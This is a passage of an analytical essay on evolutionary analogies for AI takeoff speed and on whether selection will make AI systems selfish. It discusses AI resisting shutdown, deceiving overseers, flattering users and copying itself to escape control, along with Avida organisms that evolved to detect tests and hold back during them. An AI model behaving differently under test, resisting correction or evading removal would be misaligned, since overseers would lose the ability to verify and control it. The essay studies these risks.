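The table gives a rough version of the calculation behind the first three steps, using Pope's assumptions. In the table, a "step" means either one small change to a brain or one generation of natural selection.

| Quantity | Rough value |
|---|---|
| Changes to one brain per second (assumed) | 2 |
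| Seconds in a 20-year generation | 631 million |
| Learning steps in one brain per generation | 1.26 billion |
| Evolutionary steps in the same time | 1 |
| Share of learning that culture preserves (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Learning steps preserved for each evolutionary step | 126,000 |

The last number shouldn't be taken literally. A generation of natural selection acts on a whole population and may make more than one small change to a brain, and people learn much that their neighbours already know. But even if culture preserved only one ten-millionth of what people learn, it would add 126 learning steps for each evolutionary step. The calculation supports the claim that culture is much faster than genetic change, but not any particular ratio.

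Developers waste some computation because they usually train a new model from scratch instead of continuing from the old one. Pope argues that this waste is small because each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Reusing that earlier work would help a little, but it could not make progress a hundred thousand times faster.

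Some anthropologists also trace humanity's lead to culture. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people without know-how passed down from earlier generations are not much more intelligent than other apes. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it is an advantage only if there is plenty worth learning, but know-how builds up only in a species that already learns well. Henrich speculates that our ancestors overcame this problem by living on the ground, which freed their hands for tools and brought them together in larger groups, where they could watch one another. Natural selection then favoured better learners, who added to the culture.

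Henrich's account supports Pope on the cause of the jump, but it also contains a threshold. Once knowledge could accumulate, slightly better learning made an enormous difference. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through ten people on average before it is lost. At 95 per cent it passes through twenty, and at 99 per cent through a hundred. Gradual improvement in learning can therefore produce much faster improvement in knowledge. But some skills are easier to copy than others, so they would not all start to accumulate at once.

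Whether AI can repeat the human jump depends on whether it has already crossed this threshold. A language model learns from centuries of human writing, so in one sense it begins with culture. But that knowledge came from people, and an AI that could add to it by itself might cross a threshold of its own. Such an AI would also lack some human limits, since people age, die and can't copy what they know directly into another brain.

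### Christiano on changing selection pressures

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised a different objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that natural selection did not favour the ability to invent technology until late in human evolution. Before then, it favoured the skills chimpanzees needed for their own way of life. An animal slightly better than others at passing on knowledge might benefit its whole group, but it would have few extra offspring itself.

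A process can steadily improve the quality it selects for while other qualities change abruptly. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for a research project and learns it very fast because of years of related mathematics. The physicist's skill in algebra jumps without a similar jump in their skill in physics. Christiano expects AI to improve without a jump, like the physicist's skill in physics, because developers try to make every model more useful than the last.

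Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Yudkowsky agreed that natural selection had not favoured technology, but thought this made the human case more alarming. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also design nuclear power stations. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to produce new abilities in many fields at once. AI developers might come across a similar change. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano assumed progress would be smooth wherever conditions differed from those of evolution.

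This reply shows that a small change can have very wide effects, but not how much of the effect came from the brain alone. If culture caused most of it, the change may have been one that made knowledge worth accumulating. Such a change would be a poor guide to what happens when a developer modifies a model already trained on much of what people know.

Christiano's argument has a weakness too, because developers may not always pursue the most useful abilities. Ngo points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If a good idea is overlooked while computing gets cheaper, whoever finally tries it has more computing power, so the jump may be larger. Developers may also train for what they can easily measure and hope that other abilities follow, and training would then work much as natural selection did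 with chimpanzees.

Ngo gives very rough odds for three explanations of why other animals lack advanced culture. The first, at 45 per cent, is that natural selection did not favour cultural skills directly. For example, language is useless to the first animal that has it, because no other animal understands it. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best. The second, at 40 per cent, is that cultural skills are of little use to a species without other human-like abilities. The third, at 15 per cent, is that they are too complex to evolve in such a species. If the second or third is right, steady work on AI might still produce sudden gains.

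He also suggests a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would advance more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards doubting this, while the reader with the physics example expects it. Nobody can run the experiment, but AI developers do something similar when they select for ability throughout, and their results are better evidence about AI than the fossil record.

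### Byrnes's three ingredients

Steven Byrnes answered Pope in a post on LessWrong in 2025. He had already argued in 2021 that evolution was a poor comparison for AI training, and he still thought so. But he considered Pope's account of human progress incomplete, because it concentrated on how much people pass on. Byrnes says that open-ended progress needs three ingredients:

- People must produce and share new ideas.
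- They must pick out the ideas that are true or useful.
- They must keep those ideas and build further ones on top of them.

Evolution has the same ingredients: mutation, natural selection and inheritance. Language models clearly have an equivalent of mutation, since they take in and produce huge numbers of ideas. But without equivalents of selection and inheritance, an AI might produce mostly nonsense unless a person sorted through its output.

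Byrnes illustrates the second ingredient with mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information. A chess program can also improve by itself, because the rules determine who wins, and so can an AI that writes formal proofs, because software can check them. The mathematicians have no such checker, but they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at judging. Most questions in law, business or military strategy have no automatic checker either, so Byrnes thinks an AI with this kind of judgement could go far beyond what people had taught it.

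He uses an imaginary observer called Ev to show why the worry still applies without evolution. Ev watches early humans whose brains and inborn desires are already much like ours. Even with no further genetic change, people go on learning and building on one another's discoveries until they live in a world with birth control, video games and ice cream. Ev can't confidently predict what people will do with these things from watching how they behaved before the things existed.

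A developer who tests an AI and then leaves it to learn by itself is in Ev's position. The AI's discoveries give it choices that nobody tested. As in Yudkowsky's argument, experience tends to correct its false beliefs but not its bad goals. This comparison is better than one with evolution because Ev watches people learn during their lives and doesn't have to treat natural selection as a trainer.

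Ev's story gives much less support to the word "sharp". The change from early humans to the modern world took tens of thousands of years, during which an attentive observer could have noticed problems and stepped in. How quickly AI would go through a similar change depends on how fast it reasons, what experiments it needs and how soon people intervene. Byrnes also discusses the opposite claim, that good behaviour carries over to new situations better than ability does. He thinks the two claims rest partly on different assumptions about how much an AI does by itself and how much people supervise it, and he remains mostly pessimistic.

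### Whether newer systems meet Pope's conditions

Pope wrote in April 2023, before developers had trained models to work through long chains of reasoning or to act as agents for many hours. He said that repeating the human jump would require the trained system to contain a learner whose measure of success left out human aims. That learner would have to do about a billion times as much learning as the process that trained it, unsupervised. Newer systems meet these conditions only in part.

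| Condition for a human-like jump | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most learning disappears, until something starts to preserve it | Partly met, since an agent loses what it worked out during a task unless someone saves it |
| The inner learner does vastly more learning than training does | Nobody has shown this |
| The inner learner runs without supervision | Sometimes met, usually for hours or days |
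| Its measure of success leaves out human aims | Uncertain, though training includes human writing and examples of good behaviour |

The first condition has changed the most. A model that reasons at length may find a useful method and lose it when the task ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. Chen and colleagues' agents kept notes between attempts, which is a simple form of accumulation. Developers also train models on the models' own successful attempts, which stores some of what the models work out in their parameters. But developers recover this learning gradually, so the waste does not end all at once.

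Chen and colleagues' experiments contained all three of Byrnes's ingredients, but the researchers supplied the scores, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether agents can make lasting progress when they have to judge their own ideas. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. That claim is now too strong for tasks with automatic scores, and whether it holds for other tasks is still an open question.

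Pope did not rule out AI-led research as a cause of very fast progress. He described a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and expected progress to accelerate sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. Another loop could begin if AI systems collected new training data, for example by running biological experiments. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would replace one process with another that was many thousands of times faster. He also thought that researchers could study both loops in advance using weaker systems. If he is right, human history doesn't help predict this kind of progress, and we need to watch AI research instead.

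### What the measurements show

Christiano proposed a test of slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise to extremely powerful AI. If takeoff is slow, world output should double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so the test has not begun. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected output to stay close to its usual trend until AI suddenly ended the human economy. On his view, any result from the test would come too late to be useful. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* adds that it is hard to tell a real break in economic growth from random variation.

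Direct measures of AI ability respond sooner. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The table gives scores for four leading models, taken from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
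| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rate rises from row to row, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a slightly different choice of models would give different rates. Using many more models, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Its later analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at those rates gives a score of 165 or 166 on Astra's release date. Astra was therefore about a month ahead of the trend, whereas a jump would have put it several years ahead. Even the change in 2024 less than doubled the speed of progress, which is very small compared with the human jump as Pope describes it.

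METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and Anthropic later estimated that the horizon was doubling about every four months.

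Even without a jump, doubling every four months means an eightfold increase each year. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could do 20-hour tasks might therefore score much the same as one that could do 2,000-hour tasks, and METR would need much longer tasks to detect a jump beyond this level.

Anthropic has published the figures most relevant to a feedback loop. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate does not show how much faster the work goes. If we use the share of work Claude led as a rough measure of AI's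 contribution, AI has not yet reached the halfway point at which Pope expected a sharp turn.

If research were a fixed amount of work, and AI did its share instantly while people took as long as before over the rest, a share of 26 per cent would make research 1.35 times as fast. A share of 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast, and 99 per cent a hundred times. A steadily rising share could therefore speed up research modestly for years and then very steeply. Real research differs from this calculation because people spend time checking the AI's work, experiments take time on scarce chips, and AI systems also do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

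AI progress can be very fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than its neighbours. The piece describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. That would be fast enough to overwhelm many institutions, but people who tracked the trend could anticipate it.

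Epoch's index is the best of the three measures for telling a jump from a fast trend, as long as its tests stay hard enough to measure further gains. The clearest sign of a jump would be a model that reached a score several years earlier than people had forecast before its release, without a matching increase in the computing power used to train it. Later models should confirm the result, since a single high score could come from training that happened to suit the tests. A rise in AI-led research would help explain a jump but would not show that one had happened.

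None of these measures tests Soares's prediction about good behaviour. Pope suggested starting by pairing methods for making models behave well with methods for making them more capable, and checking whether the capability methods weaken the behaviour methods. He expected some interference, but thought ordinary engineering could fix it. If models regularly stopped accepting shutdown after becoming more capable, despite being trained to accept it, that would support Soares even if their ability had grown gradually.

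## Whether natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish

A model might come to resist shutdown because of something its training rewarded. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described another way such resistance could become common. If some AI systems are harder to switch off than others, they will still be running when the rest have gone. He claims that natural selection will act on AI systems as literally as it acts on bacteria, and that it will make the most influential ones selfish.

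### Hendrycks's argument

1. Natural selection acts on any population that meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness.
2. AI systems will meet these conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between countries will make the selection strong, and will leave developers little freedom to resist it.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism will not hold between AI systems and humans.
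5. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Premise 2 is easy to accept, since models differ, some attract more users than others, and new models inherit features of the successful ones. But Hendrycks says car designs, languages and musical genres also meet these conditions. He thinks AI systems are more dangerous because they can act on their own and may eventually manage without people.

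For premise 3, he imagines one company telling its AI system never to break the law and another telling its system not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will tend to win business. Managers will also hand more decisions to AI each year, because checking every decision takes time that their rivals save.

How much selection matters depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose one kind of system makes up 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more copies than the others in each generation. It will make up half the population after 49 generations. If a generation is the six months between a model and its successor, that takes more than 24 years, which gives people time to notice and change course. If a generation is one day, it takes seven weeks. Hendrycks expects generations to shrink to minutes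 once AI systems design their own successors.

Whether Premise 4 is true depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. On this definition, an AI that takes over a bookkeeper's work is selfish even if it does exactly what its owner wants and never resists being switched off. This makes the premise easy to satisfy, but it also makes the conclusion much less alarming than it sounds.

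Hendrycks also makes the more specific prediction that an AI system closely tied into a company's daily work, and so expensive to remove, is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. This is plausible, and it already happens with ordinary software. Banks still run programs written decades ago because replacing them is risky. Those programs have no drive to survive, so a system can become hard to remove without one.

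He then goes through the ways altruism evolves in nature. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems are not related to us. Animals also trade favours, but an AI that is better than people at everything would gain little from trading with them. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group of only AI systems might beat a mixed one. All of this may be correct, but a Labrador is patient with a stranger's child because people chose which dogs would breed, not because of any of these mechanisms.

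### How Darwinian the evolution of AI is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions are minimal and that processes which meet them can have very different results. They use Darwinian spaces, a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. It places each population along several dimensions, with textbook cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. The growth of empires is marginal, for example, because successful empires expand but do not clearly reproduce.

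The table applies these dimensions to AI. Boudry and Friederich discuss copying, the size of changes, borrowing and planning, and the other entries follow from how developers make and sell models.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Almost perfect, so copying errors supply very little variation |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, because developers can replace a whole design |
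| Whether similar variants do about equally well | Mostly | Mostly for small changes to parameters, less so for new designs |
| Whether success depends on a variant's own features | To a large extent | Partly, since price, advertising and default settings also matter |
| Separation of the parts that reproduce from the rest | Clear in animals, where eggs and sperm reproduce and the body doesn't | Fairly clear, since developers copy the saved parameters and usually discard what happens in a conversation |
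| Source of inherited features | One or two parents | Many, because developers borrow from rivals |
| Planning | None | People plan many of the changes and do much of the selecting |

The free exchange of innovations between lineages, which Boudry and Friederich argue weakens natural selection, is one of the less important differences. Bacteria also swap genes between lineages, and this is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads. If AI developers copied a harmful feature from one another, that would help it spread too.

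Natural selection needs variation, and accurate copying limits how much arises. The machinery that copies DNA makes roughly one mistake in 100,000 letters, and repair mechanisms reduce this to about one in ten billion or fewer. Computers can check a copied file and correct it, so a population of exact copies would have no differences for selection to act on. Variation has to come from people, or from programs that change themselves or one another.

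Boudry and Friederich give most weight to planning, and above all to who does the selecting. Even if every change to a model were random, a developer who kept only the obedient variants would end up with obedient models. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses, first showing that AI systems meet a minimal definition that includes breeding by people, then predicting the selfishness that results from selection without a breeder. Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing selection with a breeder from selection without one, because competition determines the choice of a manager who must pick the most competitive system or go bankrupt.

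### Domestication and the market

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Cattle meet this definition, but most house cats choose their own mates and so are at best partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated too, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. People kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and developers can likewise drop models that deceive or grab power.

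Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders also get traits they didn't intend, as with the hens that laid well but bullied their neighbours. The comparison shows that selection need not favour selfishness when people do the selecting, but it doesn't show that they will select well.

Market competition might leave them no choice, as Hendrycks expects. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer even though airlines competed fiercely. Passengers avoid airlines that crash. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the airline's security failures and the legal costs that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation.

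In aviation, though, the people who die in a crash are mostly the airline's customers. An AI system that helps its owner by deceiving outsiders harms people who didn't choose it, and its owner has no reason to replace it unless the law provides one. Boudry and Friederich make their optimism conditional on safety standards, liability and customers who care about safety. They also accept that engineers understand aircraft much better than trained networks, and that a general-purpose system can fail in many more ways than a reactor. The dispute about markets is therefore mainly about how well governments will regulate AI and how much customers will care about safety, which biology can't settle.

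### Drexler on what selection preserves

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2025 that people misidentify what selection acts on in AI. Training keeps some parameters and changes others, and developers keep the procedures that produce good models. Neither process involves AI systems that struggle to survive.

Hendrycks could reply that genes don't struggle to survive either, yet natural selection produced animals that do. But an animal has to survive to pass on its genes, whereas copying a language model's parameters doesn't normally depend on any particular running copy surviving. When a conversation ends, the running copy stops, but the saved file is unaffected. A copy that begged to continue would not leave more descendants unless its begging influenced somebody who decides which models to keep.

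Drexler's argument therefore works well against the claim that AI systems will acquire a survival drive simply because developers select among them. It is weaker where a system's own behaviour affects how often its parameters get copied. This would clearly be true of a system that copied itself to other computers, and also of a chatbot that made its users demand its return.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal PNAS about what they call evolvable AI. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use "can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They think it may soon emerge from present trends and could bring about a new major transition in evolution.

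The paper distinguishes two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control copying, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI, so both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario is the one to fear.

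According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the three researchers expect AI to evolve fast because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design rather than by lucky mutation. They want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Design makes evolution faster, but in Godfrey-Smith's framework it also makes the process less Darwinian. Fast evolution is not a reason to expect selfishness if the designers want something else. AI would evolve both quickly and towards selfishness only if someone, or some AI, designs the changes while nobody controls which variants spread.

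### Parasites in Tierra and deception in Avida

The best evidence about the ecosystem scenario comes from programs that evolve inside a computer. Thomas Ray started the Tierra simulation in 1990 with a self-copying program he had written by hand. This ancestor was 80 instructions long, and the simulated memory had room for 60,000. When the memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Ray added random mutations but did not score the programs.

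Before long, a program only 45 instructions long appeared. It had lost the instructions for copying, and it reproduced by running those of a neighbour. This parasite had about half as much code to copy as its host, so it multiplied quickly, but it couldn't reproduce without hosts nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways round it. Other programs evolved that captured a parasite's processing time when it tried to run their code, and used that time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Once these programs had taken over, some evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats soon invaded the groups.

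Exploitation spread in Tierra because the programs copied themselves, varied, competed for limited memory and could run one another's code. The programs had no intelligence or intent, so this is good evidence that an ecosystem scenario can produce harmful behaviour without either.

Tierra gives much less reason to expect that evolvable AI would become ever more intelligent. Short programs had an advantage there, and evolution produced a self-copier of 22 instructions that needed 146 steps to reproduce, while its ancestor needed 839. In Avida, a later system of the same kind, the biologist Luis Zaman introduced parasites that used their host's energy to run their own code. The International Society for Artificial Life reports that this made the hosts more diverse and more complex. Whether complexity grows depends on the environment, and nobody knows what environment escaped AI systems would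 meet.

Another episode in Avida is closer to the worry about testing. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from reproducing faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction eventually sped up anyway, because organisms had evolved to recognise the test by its inputs and hold back their reproduction during it. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those outside it. The organisms evolved to act partly at random, so that some passed by luck and reproduced quickly afterwards.

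Ofria controlled the test but not what happened after it. Outside the test, organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants, so the test rewarded any variant that behaved differently in the two places. A developer who tests AI systems and then lets them spread unsupervised would create the same incentive, but a developer who also controls which ones get copied would not.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that current AI research is gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests it. Boudry points out that the agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose. By the paper's own definition this is breeding, even though a language model writes the changes.

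### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry also answered the paper in a letter to PNAS, which published *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) in July. The two sides disagree about how well breeders can control what they breed, what deception shows, how close the danger is and how much caution it justifies.

Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare disasters. Even if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. The test results would be even less informative if the system behaved differently when tested.

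Boudry and Friederich had already observed that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding inheritance, although new varieties of potato were sometimes poisonous. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, but a single rare failure of a powerful AI might do irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument here, though it is about unreliable testing and would apply even if AI systems did not evolve.

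The April paper also argues that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect human control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might let it escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess is a poor test because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that uses computers and writes to people has many more ways to evade its overseers. Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't make a system want to escape, but a system that did want to escape would be more dangerous if it were more capable.

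Boudry thinks language models behave deceptively mainly because they continue stories as human writing suggests. If deception had evolved, deceptive systems would have left more successors than honest ones over many generations, but companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives an AI power over humans wherever it comes from, and that the AI could use this power to start copying itself. This explains why deception is dangerous, but in making this argument they give up the claim that deception in present models is evidence of evolution.

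Boudry and Friederich also called one version of the deception argument circular, since an AI that hides its selfishness in order to survive must already be selfish. But deception doesn't always require prior selfishness. Ofria's organisms had no motives to hide, and selection still produced behaviour that worked as deception. This took many generations of uncontrolled copying, however, which present AI systems lack.

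Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines without explicit instructions, sometimes by exploiting security weaknesses. They agree that these abilities did not evolve, but present them as a possible way into the ecosystem scenario. Natural selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

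The two sides had also argued about the April paper's reference to a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spread in wild animals for millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say they only meant that scientists knew how such a pandemic could start, and that stricter rules might have prevented it. On that reading, the comparison is about regulation and is not evidence of how soon AI could evolve.

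Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This stronger rule doesn't help governments choose between measures, because it ignores what the measures cost. They also find it alarming that their intuition matches Hendrycks's, but they had read his paper and cite it, so the two opinions are not independent.

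The disagreement over principle matters less in practice than the tone of the exchange suggests. Boudry also thinks governments should probably ban agents that copy themselves in the wild, and he expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or because someone releases them.

### What would happen if AI systems went feral

The April paper warns that imperfect attempts to remove escaped systems would favour the ones best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary copies and one evasive copy have escaped. In each round, defenders delete 90 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and each surviving copy then makes two more. After five rounds there would be, on average, about eight evasive copies and two ordinary ones.

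| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 58 | 58 |

The defenders appear to be winning for five rounds, but then the total number of copies starts to rise. If they deleted more than two-thirds of the evasive copies in each round, those would die out too. Without the evasive variant, the outbreak would end, so the outcome depends largely on whether escaped systems can produce variants that help them survive.

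Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that depends on a single host tends to disappear along with it, and escaped AI would depend on computers and electricity that people maintain. Parasites with several hosts are less restricted, and a fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has helped drive dozens of species to extinction.

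Escaped systems would also start with the traits people gave them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on animals and plants that have gone wild, reports that domestication often leaves organisms less able to live without people, although some manage it. One of Boudry's readers commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI systems can lose such traits faster than dogs can, and users already remove the refusals from published models with a little extra training.

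### Three cases

A few real cases, described below, test both positions. In each, something spread or survived because of its effects on computers or people.

| Case | What gets copied | What varies | Who or what selects | Which trait gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer viruses since the 1980s | Program code | Mostly what authors rewrite, though some viruses disguise their own code | Security software, updates and the authors | Avoiding detection |
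| GPT-4o in 2025 | A model's parameters, and features borrowed for its successors | Differences between models and updates | Users and OpenAI | Warmth that made users want to keep it |
| Chatbot personas | Prompts that users post and reuse | The wording, which users and chatbots change | Users, chatbots' responses and forum moderators | Persuading users to preserve and share the persona |

Computer viruses come closest to feral software. The first to spread widely among IBM-compatible computers appeared in 1986, and by 1990 some viruses encrypted themselves differently in each copy, which changed their appearance but not what they could do. Copying accidents have occasionally produced new variants, but people made the important improvements. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection.

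Boudry finds it reassuring that decades of this arms race have not ended in catastrophe. The reassurance is limited, because defenders have so far faced viruses that can't invent new methods of attack by themselves. An AI that could copy itself and rewrite its own methods could invent them. Defenders would have AI too, so we can't tell from the record who would win.

In the second case, many ChatGPT users had become attached to GPT-4o, a model that often flattered them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the flattery worse. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, though it said it had found no increase in flattery in its tests.

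Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that proposals to get rid of charming AI systems would cause outrage, and this happened with GPT-4o. A trait of the model helped keep its parameters in use, without the model needing a wish to survive, and a related trait reappeared in its successor. But OpenAI decided at each stage which models to run, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The case shows that users can put pressure on a developer, as customers can on a breeder, but the model had not escaped OpenAI's control.

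The third case is the least certain. In 2025 the writer Adele Lopez collected examples of chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, that had taken on a mystical persona in long conversations. Some users posted prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots, and others tried these prompts and posted their own versions. No company decided which prompts would spread. A prompt was more likely to spread if it convinced people they had met a being worth saving.

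This looks more like blind selection than either of the other cases, but the text of the prompts evolves while the model's parameters stay the same. When a company replaces the model, the prompts may stop working. Chain letters spread in much the same way, by promising luck to people who copied them and misfortune to those who didn't. The evidence also consists of collected examples. To show selection, researchers would have to trace which prompts descended from which and find out whether those with a particular feature left more copies.

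### Thresholds for regulators

Regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem unless they can tell which one they are looking at. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools, code or parameters persist
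- what can produce such changes, for example further training, or rewriting its own instructions
- what favours some variants over others, such as test scores, users' attention, or success in avoiding removal
- what the system can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers and robots

A single agent can have several of these properties without being able to evolve. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system whose agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. Its changes persist, but a single agent is not a population. It would become one if it could start copies of itself that kept the changes.

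Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to record where each version came from, as breeders keep pedigrees. They would bar agents from obtaining cloud computing or releasing themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke any variant. These rules are clear, but they don't define how much persistence or selection is too much.

Epidemiologists measure the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The equivalent for an AI system is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. In the example of the escaped systems, it was 0.3 for ordinary copies and 1.5 for evasive ones. Developers could estimate it in a sealed network before releasing an agent, then repeat the test with variants that the agent had produced.

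Pedigrees and tests of this kind would cover models and agents that have a developer, but not the persona prompts, which users copy from public forums and no company owns. The companies that run chatbots would have to look for similar prompts from many unconnected users to detect those.

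## How researchers say evolutionary comparisons should be used

Boudry and Hendrycks disagree about whether chatbots are evolving, partly because they disagree about when a biological idea applies outside biology. Economists and biologists were arguing about that question long before chatbots existed.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstractions

In June 2008, some months before their debate about sudden AI growth, Yudkowsky dismissed Hanson's growth modes as "surface analogies" and offered "deep causes" instead. Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. He argued that an abstraction leaves out some details to emphasise others, and that its value depends on its purpose. For example, a hammer and a mask might have the same texture and colours, which would matter to someone choosing wall decorations but wouldn't affect the cost of carrying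 them. Hanson claimed that growth economics supplied useful abstractions for thinking about machine minds, and that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one name nearly settles the argument in advance. He asked where the category came from. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because we know what its poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method can work even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

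He also found a flaw in Hanson's example. Hanson had written that volume and mass determine how burdensome a hammer is to carry in a tool kit. But a thin pin ten feet long has little volume and would still be a great nuisance to carry. We only notice that shape also matters when we imagine packing the kit.

The dispute affects the forecasts. Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time, about a month, did not depend on what caused the speed-up. Yudkowsky thought that drugs adding a few IQ points might cut the doubling time to about seven years, while an AI that redesigned itself could grow much faster than Hanson expected. Hanson replied that he had given an overall estimate and never claimed that every innovation would have the same effect. That is a fair defence, but it means the estimate should change once we know which innovation is coming.

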